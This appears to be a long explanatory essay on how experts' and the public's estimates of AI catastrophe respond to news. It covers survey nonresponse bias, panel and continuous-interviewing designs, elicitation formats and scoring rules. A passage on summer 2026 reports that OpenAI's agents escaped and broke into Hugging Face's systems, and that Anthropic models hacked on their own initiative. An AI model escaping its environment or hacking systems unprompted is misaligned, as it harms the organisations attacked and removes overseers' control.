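
In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether 80 experts and 89 superforecasters could persuade one another. For four months they forecast the chances of various disasters, read one another's reasoning and argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

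Four months of argument barely moved either group. In 2023 the Institute tried again, asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups converged but remained far apart, with the worried group's odds falling from 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times.

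The tournament participants heard the other side's best arguments at length, from people they could question. If that changed their minds so little, a newspaper article that repeats familiar arguments should change them even less. But the participants had already formed a view, and many researchers have not. A machine-learning researcher who never thinks about extinction may be more like the newcomers at the Harvard event than like a tournament participant.

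By September 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had come due for the Institute to score them. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

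On the Olympiad question alone, the result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. But forecasters who gave high estimates of long-term risk were no more accurate on the short-term questions than those who gave low ones, so this result doesn't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. People disagree about more than AI progress, and a superforecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that people will keep control of a machine that wins it.

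The tournament ended before AI coverage surged in 2023, so that coverage cannot have caused the gap between superforecasters and experts. LEAP's superforecasters moved a good way towards the experts over nine months in 2025 and 2026, though on a different question, AI's importance. Events may have shifted superforecasters' views where argument in the tournament had not.

### How news could reach an expert

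An expert who is not swayed by an article's tone could still be influenced through colleagues. Many well-known researchers have published a p(doom), and websites collect them. Besides familiar names such as Hinton, Musk and Amodei, the eleven people listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) include:

- Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum: 10%
- Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun: 20%
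- Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI: 46%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: more than 95%

A researcher with no firm view of their own may reasonably start from figures like these, but the people on the list have read one another, so the estimates contain less independent judgement than their number suggests. The estimates also refer to different events. Christiano's 46% covers every way humanity might irreversibly ruin its future soon after building powerful AI, and his estimate for an AI takeover was about half that.

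Deferring to colleagues also makes a group slow to respond to evidence. Suppose every researcher believes 10%, and then an incident privately convinces each of them that the right figure is 20%. If they all report the average of their own view and the last published figure, the next three surveys will find 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%. Someone looking at this series might think that years of press coverage were gradually raising researchers' estimates, when all the evidence had arrived at the start.

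**Round numbers.** Four of the eleven estimates on that list, those of Buterin, Hinton, Amodei and Musk, are 10% or a range that starts there. In September 2026, Hubinger estimated "over 10%". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave "at least a 10% chance" and called that figure ridiculously high. If both figures had been calculated, their match would be a coincidence, because Hubinger's was for the next decade and the report mentions no deadline for Nanda's.

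Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, the figure isn't really a measurement, but the public hears it as one, and people would not board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

Rounding can also hide real changes of mind. A researcher whose estimate is exactly 5%, and who reports only multiples of five, will not report 10% until their estimate passes 7.5%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.54. In a large group, weaker evidence will still move some people across a rounding boundary, so the mean should respond, but the median may not. This is a reason to give more weight to the steady means in Grace's surveys than to the steady medians.

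A researcher's career can raise or lower their estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that understanding the technical difficulties could raise AI researchers' estimates, but that people who think the dangers are manageable may be more likely to choose the career. Employees may also hesitate to say that their employer's product could kill everyone, while safety researchers depend on other people believing that the danger is worth studying.

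Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, a wave of publicity could raise the estimates experts give in public without changing their private opinions, as in an availability cascade. Grace's surveys are anonymous, so they should be less affected than the collections of famous people's estimates.

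**Attention to one scenario.** News can also determine which danger an expert thinks about. In 2026 that was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The research paper *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Coxon's resignation post in its introduction, cites a news report for it, and notes that it brought such questions to a broader audience. The idea dates back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, so the post did not tell researchers anything new, but it helped make the subject prominent in their thinking two months later.

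Experts who have read more about a danger tend to rate it higher. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and Grace's respondents seemed to give higher estimates if they had thought more about the risk beforehand. Reading may have persuaded them, as journal coverage may have influenced the physicians, but worried people also choose to read more. At the Harvard event, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to their estimates before the event, but everyone there had chosen to attend, so people who were unconcerned and unfamiliar with the subject were mostly absent.

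### Experts as the source of the news

AI researchers supply much of the news about AI catastrophe, whereas the physicians in the 1983 study wrote little of the journals' coverage. Neri and Cozman traced the surge of alarm on Twitter in late 2014 to experts' public statements, and the September 2026 surge began with a resignation and a colleague's estimate.

The press passed on concerns about AI that experts already had. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey completed by 2013. The median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and the group estimated about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Many respondents had attended specialist conferences on the subject, so they were hardly typical, but the 2014 headlines could not have influenced them.

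When a statement becomes news, some other experts make statements of their own. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine experts' warnings within two days of Coxon's post, and reported that the post had prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. Most of the nine had probably held their views for some time and chose that week to express them, though a reader could easily think they had all just discovered a danger.

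The loop makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom. A journalist might report that "experts put the risk at 10%", and a researcher without a settled view might adopt that figure. The next survey would then count the researcher as another expert who says 10% and seem to confirm the report, even though the researcher's answer was not independent. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The most widely publicised estimates were well above the median researcher's 5%, yet averages stayed flat between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that it was not common then.

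### Whether the evidence came first

Expert estimates and news coverage may change together because both respond to the same events, with experts learning of them earlier. People who work at AI companies use systems months before the public does. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter on slowing AI development. Coxon resigned about two months later, so his post could not have prompted them to sign.

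The signatories' comments refer more to their own work than to press coverage. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, wrote of accelerating progress, "We see this directly in our evaluation work." That work tests whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, described being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", however often she updated her predictions.

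Chan's remark suggests underreaction, since someone who updated correctly would be surprised in both directions. The tournament's experts made the same mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad. If experts tend to underreact to evidence, then when their estimates jump after a wave of news, the news could be prompting a correction that was already due.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that the incidents of summer 2026 raised concern independently of the publicity. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A pause is expensive, so it is better evidence of real concern than an interview. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in July that three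 of its models had hacked on their own initiative. Amodei did not call for a slowdown in those terms until September, when the publicity was at its height, and he may have been responding to the incidents, the publicity or both.

Experts who see the evidence before the public does can still misjudge it. In the study of physicians, first-hand encounters with a disease had the clearest association with higher estimates. A researcher who spends every day trying to make models misbehave sees far more misbehaviour than the average user, and may forget how hard they had to look for it. An engineer whose models mostly write correct code could instead underestimate how often models misbehave. So if safety researchers turn out to give higher estimates than their colleagues, they may know more, or they may be generalising from unrepresentative experience.

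Repeated surveys could distinguish a response to evidence from a response to coverage, because the two would leave different traces:

| Comparison | If experts respond to evidence | If experts respond to coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents disclosed in July 2026, publicity peaking in September | Estimates rise by July | Estimates rise in September |
| Company staff and university researchers | Staff move first, before the public announcement | Both move when the story breaks |
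| A technical result that gets little press | Estimates move | Estimates stay put |
| Heavy coverage with no technical news | Estimates stay put | Estimates move |
| A quiet month some time later | Estimates hold | Estimates drift back |

The third and fourth rows both have real examples. While LEAP's panellists were answering questions in May 2026, the research group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its test of how long a software task AI can complete reliably. The model completed tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes, double the previous record. The median expert on the panel had expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so it was most of the way there with seven months left. Few newspaper readers will have heard about it. By contrast, Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 dominated the news for days but revealed almost no information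 about what AI could do.

Surveying experts every few weeks would be enough to test whether an incident changed their estimates, and LEAP already questions its panel roughly once a month. It would have to ask the same people the same catastrophe question several times, record the date of each answer, and ask what they had read and whether they had known of an incident before it became public. Grace's surveys are too far apart for this. Fourteen months separated the second from the third, and many other events in that time could have changed researchers' minds.

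## Correcting surveys

Even if Grace surveyed AI researchers every few weeks, the results could be misleading if the people who reply in a week of alarming news differ from those who reply in a quiet one. News can change who answers a survey, what they have in mind when they answer, and what they will admit to thinking, without changing anyone's beliefs. Survey designers can correct for most of this, though the methods have drawbacks.

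### Who answers

Most people ignore requests to take a survey. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, proposed an explanation of who takes part. Each person gives each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, a weight called its leverage, which can push them towards taking part or away from it. A feature's effect also depends on its salience, which here means how prominent the request makes it, not how prominent the subject is in the news. A person who worries about AI may accept an invitation to "a survey on the dangers of AI" and delete one to "a short survey, $5". Someone short of money might do the opposite.

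According to this theory, a low response rate does little harm if the topic doesn't affect who replies. If it does, the people who reply will have different views from those who don't, which causes nonresponse bias. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), by Groves, Presser and Dipko, tested this in an experiment with five topics and five groups chosen for their connection to those topics. It also varied the incentive, because money should attract people who find the topic dull. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* cites the experiment among research linking interest in a topic to survey participation.

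Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, tried to measure the effect. They asked 1,937 members of a US mobile panel how likely they would be to answer government surveys on various topics, and converted the answers into response rates with a rule of thumb from market research. The estimated rate was 58% for topics on which people thought it very important to take part, and 10% for those on which they thought it not at all important. The true gap is probably smaller, because people who think it important to take part in a survey will tend to say that they would, and nobody checked whether they did.

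A much smaller gap is enough to create a false trend. Suppose 40% of adults are worried about AI catastrophe, and a poll normally gets replies from 10% of them and 8% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people the pollster contacts, 40 worried people and 48 others reply, so measured worry is 40/88, or 45%. Then a month of alarming news raises the worried group's response rate to 15%. With 60 worried people and 48 others replying, measured worry rises to 60/108, or 56%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

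The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

measured odds = true odds × (response rate of the worried ÷ response rate of the others)

In the example, the true odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 10/8 gives odds of 0.83, or 45%, and multiplying by 15/8 gives odds of 1.25, or 56%. The error depends only on the ratio of the two groups' reply rates. If both groups replied at 2%, the poll would give the correct 40%. If the ratio stayed at 10/8 every month, the poll would be about five points too high but would not show a false trend.

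By the same rule, a small change in who replied could have produced the 3-point rise that Reuters/Ipsos found in September 2026. People with a negative view of AI would have had to become about 14% more likely to reply relative to everyone else, for example if their response rate rose from 7% to 8% while everyone else's stayed the same.

A jump in the overall response rate, like the rise from 8.8% to 10.8% in the example, would be a warning sign that the mix of respondents has changed. But a steady rate wouldn't rule this out, since worried people could reply more often while others reply less.

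### Phantom swings

Election pollsters have studied this problem especially closely, because they can compare their polls with election results. A well-known case is the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in October 2012, after which Obama's lead in the polls vanished. Gelman, Goel and colleagues concluded in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that most of this swing came from a change in who answered the polls.

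In two Pew polls of the 2012 presidential race, Obama led Romney by 51% to 42% in mid-September and was tied with him at 46% just after the debate. The share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. Votes cast in 2008 could not have changed, so either the debate had altered people's memories or fewer Obama voters were answering the phone. The polls could not show which, because Pew had interviewed different people for each one.

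Gelman and his co-authors also used a daily survey on Microsoft's Xbox games console. They analysed 83,283 users who had answered at least once before the debate and had given their party, ideology and past vote when they registered. The users were very unrepresentative of the electorate: 93% were male and most were under 30. To correct for this, the researchers divided voters into thousands of small groups, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. They estimated each group's views with a statistical model that also drew on similar groups, then weighted each group by its share of the electorate.

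With corrections only for state and for demographic traits such as age, sex, race and education, Obama's estimated support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the newspapers' polls. With further corrections for party, ideology and past vote, it fell by two to three points. Among the individuals followed over time, 3% had changed their choice, and only 0.5% had switched from Obama to Romney. A separate panel run by the RAND Corporation, which paid people $2 an interview and got answers from about 80% of them, also showed a much smaller swing than Pew's poll did.

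In *Beware the phantom swings*, Douglas Rivers of YouGov, who co-wrote the paper, reports the same thing from the 2016 campaign. After the release of a damaging video, Donald Trump's supporters became 4% less likely than Hillary Clinton's to take part in polls, but re-interviews found almost nobody changing sides. YouGov did find a real shift of almost four points in Clinton's lead when it re-interviewed 2,132 people after the first debate that year, though some other polls had shown ten. Rivers is chief scientist at YouGov, which sells this method, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it, but the 2012 data support the same conclusion.

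Weighting by past vote works well in election polls because past vote strongly predicts present vote, but it would help less in polls about AI. Rivers put the gap between Obama's and Romney's former voters at about 80 points. In September 2026, the gap between liberals and conservatives on whether AI might end humanity was 17 points. If a sample had ten points too many liberals and ten too few conservatives, measured concern would be only 1.7 points too high. Balancing the parties is worth doing, but it would fix little of the error in the worked example, where people reply because they are worried about AI rather than because of how they vote.

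The pollster needs to know who was worried before the news broke. A firm with a standing panel could ask new members about AI when they join, and weight later samples by those answers. In the worked example, this would hold people who were already worried at a constant share of the sample, and the false rise would disappear. No census records the true share of worried people, so the level of opinion would remain uncertain, but this matters less for measuring change. Gelman and colleagues found similar swings whichever election's voters they used as a benchmark, because opinion had moved by similar amounts within each group.

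The direction of the bias is also less predictable than in elections, where people tend to avoid pollsters when their candidate is doing badly. Alarming news about AI might make worried people more willing to answer surveys, as the worked example assumes, but it might also make some of them avoid the subject.

### The dispute over the expert samples

Another defence is to hide the topic, so that it can't influence who replies. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to respond when the researchers did not mention that the survey was about politics. Pollsters who put a few AI questions in a long general survey hide the topic even if they don't intend to. It is harder to hide the purpose of a survey sent only to AI researchers.

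Critics of Grace's 2023 survey told Scientific American that the sample was skewed towards researchers alarmed about AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers, and guessed that the people who replied would be more junior or more eager to be heard. She also objected that Grace had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed out that some of the funding came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on existential risk.

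The response rate was 15%, so there was room for a large bias. AI Impacts later set out its reasons for thinking that the bias was small:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Respondents received $50 each, which should attract people with no interest in the topic.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left in disgust at the questions on extinction.
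- Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment.
- Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction, so their absence would have made the survey look less alarming.

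In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. By the odds rule, if researchers with that view had been 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest (for instance 17.4% against 12.6%), the true share would be half, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. A difference that large is plausible, given how much less often women replied than men, so the exact median could easily be wrong. But even if researchers with that view had been twice as likely to reply, 41% of the profession would still have put the chance at 5% or more. Grace's main purpose was to find out whether concern was confined to a fringe, and the bias would have to be far larger for that to be true.

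People who opened the survey and left without answering are a smaller problem. AI Impacts says that about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5%, among everyone who looked, would fall from 58% to 49%. The remaining uncertainty is about people who never opened the survey, who could only have guessed its subject from the names on the invitation or from earlier rounds.

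The check on researchers who had thought little about the topic is the most persuasive, because strong feelings about AI risk are unlikely to have led them to respond. It can't rule out that people who find the subject silly didn't respond. In 2024 the team invited non-respondents to give their reasons, but only 12 out of tens of thousands did, too few to establish much. Two of the 12 mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

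The University College London survey, which concluded that worry was not widespread, also had a low response rate: 4%, according to AI Impacts. Someone who rejects Grace's survey because of its response rate can't consistently rely on this one.

A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures*, a forum discussion, calculated that payments to respondents had cost about $138,000, and suggested inviting 4,000 researchers at random and offering each $100. A smaller sample would have more random error, but that was not the main problem with the 2,778 responses. AI Impacts says it could still pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra recruits answer differently. If estimates fell as the payment rose, the ordinary sample would overstate researchers' concern.

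### Asking the same people again

Interviewing the same people twice removes most of the doubt about whether the average changed because different people answered. If the sample is the same, the average can change only if individuals change their answers.

*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, compares answers to general questions about AI in two surveys. The first ran in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of its 1,330 respondents took part again in June and July. The report calculates each change both by comparing the two full samples and from the changes in individual people's answers.

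| Answer | Change between samples | 95% interval | Change within people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |

So the rise in opposition to data centres was a real change of mind, at least among this panel. Over the same four months, the panel's expectations of AI's overall impact hardly changed. The survey had no question on extinction and ended in July, so it cannot show what happened in September.

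The table also shows that re-interviewing the same people makes estimates more precise. People's answers in one survey resemble their answers in the next, so much of the random variation between individuals cancels out. For the question about AI's impact, the interval within people is about three-quarters as wide, equivalent to needing about 40% fewer respondents. For a 3-point rise like the one in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 2,400 respondents would be needed each month instead of 4,100.

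Interviewing the same people repeatedly may change their answers. Someone who has had to put a number on human extinction may go and read about it, or may repeat the same number the next time to look consistent. Researchers can check for this by adding a fresh group in the second round and comparing its answers with the panel's. People also drop out. Rivers warns that endless re-interviews would bore panellists until they stopped replying, and research on political surveys found that people uninterested in politics were more likely to leave. An AI panel would presumably lose the people who care least about AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

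Interviewing an unrepresentative group, such as the self-selected audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a second time does not make it representative.

### Continuous interviewing

A before-and-after comparison requires a survey taken before the event, but nobody knows in advance when a researcher will resign or a model will escape. Pollsters can make sure they have earlier responses to compare by interviewing a small random group every day. RAND did this in 2012, when it divided its 3,666 panellists into seven groups and sent questions to one group, about 500 people, each day.

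If a firm had asked 100 people a day about AI catastrophe from late August 2026, it would have had about 1,400 answers from the two weeks before Jacob Coxon's post and 1,400 from the two weeks after. If about 35% of people were worried, the standard error of the change would be about 1.8 points, so the survey could detect a rise of five points but not one of two or three. Daily interviews all year would also show whether concern rose after the July incident or only with the September publicity, and how long the rise lasted.

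Each person has to receive the questions on a randomly chosen day. Otherwise early and late respondents differ in other ways, since the late ones are often people who needed several reminders. Grace's 2022 survey was open from 12 June to 3 August, long enough for something newsworthy to happen, but this problem would make a difference between early and late replies hard to interpret. The Annenberg survey did its summer interviews in two batches of about 650 people each, in late June and mid-July. The margin of error on the difference between two samples of that size is about seven points, so comparing them would reveal only a large shift.

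Continuous interviewing is expensive because most of the money is spent on days when nothing happens. It can also produce phantom swings in opinion, since the people who reply the day after a big story may be the ones who have just read it. A panel whose members' earlier views are on record solves this problem and supplies the missing measurement from before the story, so RAND's design is a good model for AI surveys.

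### Keeping the wording, and recording the news people saw

Pollsters who lack the money for a panel can at least repeat the same question. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share who were more concerned went as follows:

| Date | More concerned than excited |
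|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Concern jumped by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when AI first became a daily news story, and has stayed at about the same level through three years of heavy coverage. This fits a one-time change in opinion, or most easily alarmed people having become concerned early on, much better than it fits the idea that each new wave of coverage raises concern. The survey question is about daily life, not catastrophe, so fear of extinction could have changed differently.

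Pew changed its wording after the first survey and says so in a footnote. The safest way to change a question is to ask half of the sample the old version and half the new one in the same month, which measures how much of any difference comes from the wording. YouGov did not report such an overlap when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race, so results across its series are hard to compare. Even when the wording stays the same, its meaning can change, because "AI" probably brought to mind something quite different in 2021 from what it does in 2026. Keeping the wording also keeps the question's faults, such as the mixing of probability with worry in YouGov's question about concern.

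None of these designs shows why somebody changed their mind. For that, researchers need to know what news each person saw. The simplest way is to ask, but people's answers are unreliable. The Annenberg survey asked respondents how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, and the correlation between their answers in the two waves was only 0.56, lower than for their opinion of AI's impact (0.64). Some respondents will have heard more or less by the summer, but if the rest of the variation is random error, it will make any link between news and p(doom) look weaker than it is. If a person's p(doom) truly rose by 4 points for each step up the exposure scale, an analysis using these answers could find a rise of only about 2.2 points (0.56 × 4).

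Asking about specific facts should work better than asking how much coverage respondents have seen. A pollster could ask whether respondents had heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and when. Logging the articles and posts that volunteers open would be more accurate still, but few people would agree to it, and those who did might be unusual.

### Different wordings of the extinction question

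Grace's team expected wording to matter, so it gave randomly chosen groups versions of the extinction question with different causes and deadlines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for 2023:

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
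| Future AI advances | next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The deadline lowered the share of respondents giving at least 10% by six points, about two and a half standard errors. A drop is expected, since a catastrophe within a century is a narrower event than one at any time. The four-point difference between the first two rows repeats the inconsistency in the 2022 survey, but it could easily be due to chance. Naming a cause may also have helped some respondents imagine how extinction could happen.

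These differences are small compared with the effect of format on the same survey's forecasts of human-level AI. Half of the respondents named the year by which it would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave its probability by certain fixed years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34. A reader who compared one format in 2022 with the other in 2023 would have concluded that expert opinion had changed greatly or not at all, depending on which format came first. Since Grace used both formats equally each time, the comparison between years is fairer than either figure alone.

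Deadlines also strongly affect the public's answers. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a deadline, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss's poll for Rethink Priorities that month set deadlines and got much lower figures, 22% for extinction within 50 years and 9% within 10. The scales and samples differed, but much of the gap probably comes from YouGov respondents who were thinking of the distant future.

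Rethink Priorities also tried to account for people hiding a worry that might look foolish. It asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents called it at least moderately likely themselves. Respondents may have been holding back a little, or they may overestimate how worried others are, as one would expect if coverage of AI risk makes worry seem common. If the gap narrowed after a wave of publicity, that would at least suggest that people had become more willing to admit worry.

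### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of elicitation format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Besides experts and superforecasters, the Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), its report, describes two ways of asking them about extinction by 2100.

Respondents first answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same group, the researchers showed ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

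The second estimate for AI is about 600,000 times lower than the first. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. No news story is known to have moved an estimate nearly as much. Most of these people probably had no definite view on AI extinction that either format could record.

An obvious explanation is that asking for percentages raises the answers. Many people treat 1% as the smallest number available, even if they mean "almost impossible". Rethink Priorities found in an earlier US survey that the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Some of the people who answered 1% would presumably have given a far smaller number if the format had encouraged it. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (2023), Avital Morris and the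 Forecasting Research Institute write that people may round a tiny probability to zero or, once asked about it, give it too much weight.

The objection to the odds format is that its examples pull answers down. A list that includes lightning and the presidency suggests that the researcher is asking about something very rare, just as a box marked "%" suggests a number between 1 and 99. A respondent may call extinction "much less likely than being struck by lightning" only because lightning was on the list. The median respondent rated AI extinction less likely than a newborn becoming president, the rarest of the examples quoted above.

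The experiment also switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of the question, with percentages or odds and with or without examples. They could also vary the examples, so that some people see lightning and others see only more common risks, such as dying in a car crash. If the answers changed with the examples, the effect would be anchoring, but if they changed with the switch from percentages to odds, people would be struggling with decimals.

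AI Impacts argues that the same problem probably doesn't affect the median in Grace's survey of experts. A researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they can't all have meant a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice how rare extinction-sized events are, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. These are good arguments against an effect as large as the one seen among the public, whose median of 2% was much closer to the bottom of the range. They don't rule out a smaller effect, say from 5% to 1%, and only a test on experts would settle the question. As far as AI Impacts knew in 2025, only one study had found the effect.

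Some people have proposed question formats that might influence answers less. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum discussion of the Institute's plans, includes the idea of asking for the order of magnitude first and the exact figure afterwards. A respondent would decide whether the chance was nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 before choosing between 1% and 2%. But the list of magnitudes must have a highest and a lowest option, and people may drift towards the middle of it. Even switching from a text box to buttons lowered the starting estimates in AI Impacts' experiment on arguments.

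Since no answer format is neutral, the best approach is to use several and publish all the results. A pollster would randomly assign respondents to answer in percentages, odds or magnitudes, and keep the same mix in every survey. Readers could then see how much the level of the estimates depends on the format, and better judge whether estimates had changed between surveys. If a news event moved the median from 2% to 3% in one format and from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 20 million in another, both would have risen by half, and the format would be unlikely to explain the rise. If only the percentages moved, the cause could be a few people switching from one round number to the next.

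Changing the answer format may affect people's estimates of AI's share of the risk less than their estimates of the risk itself. In the survey of college graduates, the median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, even though the estimates themselves were several hundred thousand times lower in odds. A survey may therefore be able to track whether people see AI as a growing part of the danger to humanity even when it can't measure how large they think that danger is.

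Splitting a sample evenly among three formats makes the margin of error on each result about 1.7 times as wide. It also produces three figures instead of one. Most journalists will report only one of them, and the most alarming makes the best headline, so a pollster who wants to limit selective reporting should choose the main format before seeing the answers and print the other two results next to the main one.

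## Correcting forecasts

Forecasting tournaments score people on what later happens, which gives them a reason to think harder that even a well-designed survey does not. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "P(doom)" "suddenly mainstream" and joked that it lets people make up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in mind. Scoring is the usual remedy for made-up numbers, but it works only if someone eventually learns the outcome.

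### Why scoring fails for extinction

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better.

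The table shows the scores of a forecaster who believes that an event has a 5% chance.

| Forecast reported | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0700 |

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting raises it by the square of the difference between r and p.

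Nobody can collect a prize or suffer a bad score after human extinction. Forecasters are scored only if humanity survives, so 0% is the best report whatever they believe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking someone whether the firm that will pay them is about to go bankrupt. Organisers can score a random tenth of ordinary questions without distorting forecasts, because random selection shrinks every expected penalty equally. That doesn't work for extinction, because whether anyone gets a score depends on the answer. People could still score forecasts after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but few of today's forecasters will be alive to be scored on a question about 2100.

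Forecasters also care about the truth and their reputations, so they don't all answer zero. In mid-2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. That may be their honest opinion, but they also have an incentive to give a low number, and nobody can tell how much it affected the estimate.

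### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't known. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to research carefully and answer honestly then have a financial incentive to do the same.

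Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on any answer they all expect. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If the others know that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too, but only if careful modelling leads everyone to the same answer. That is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after four months of argument in the persuasion tournament.

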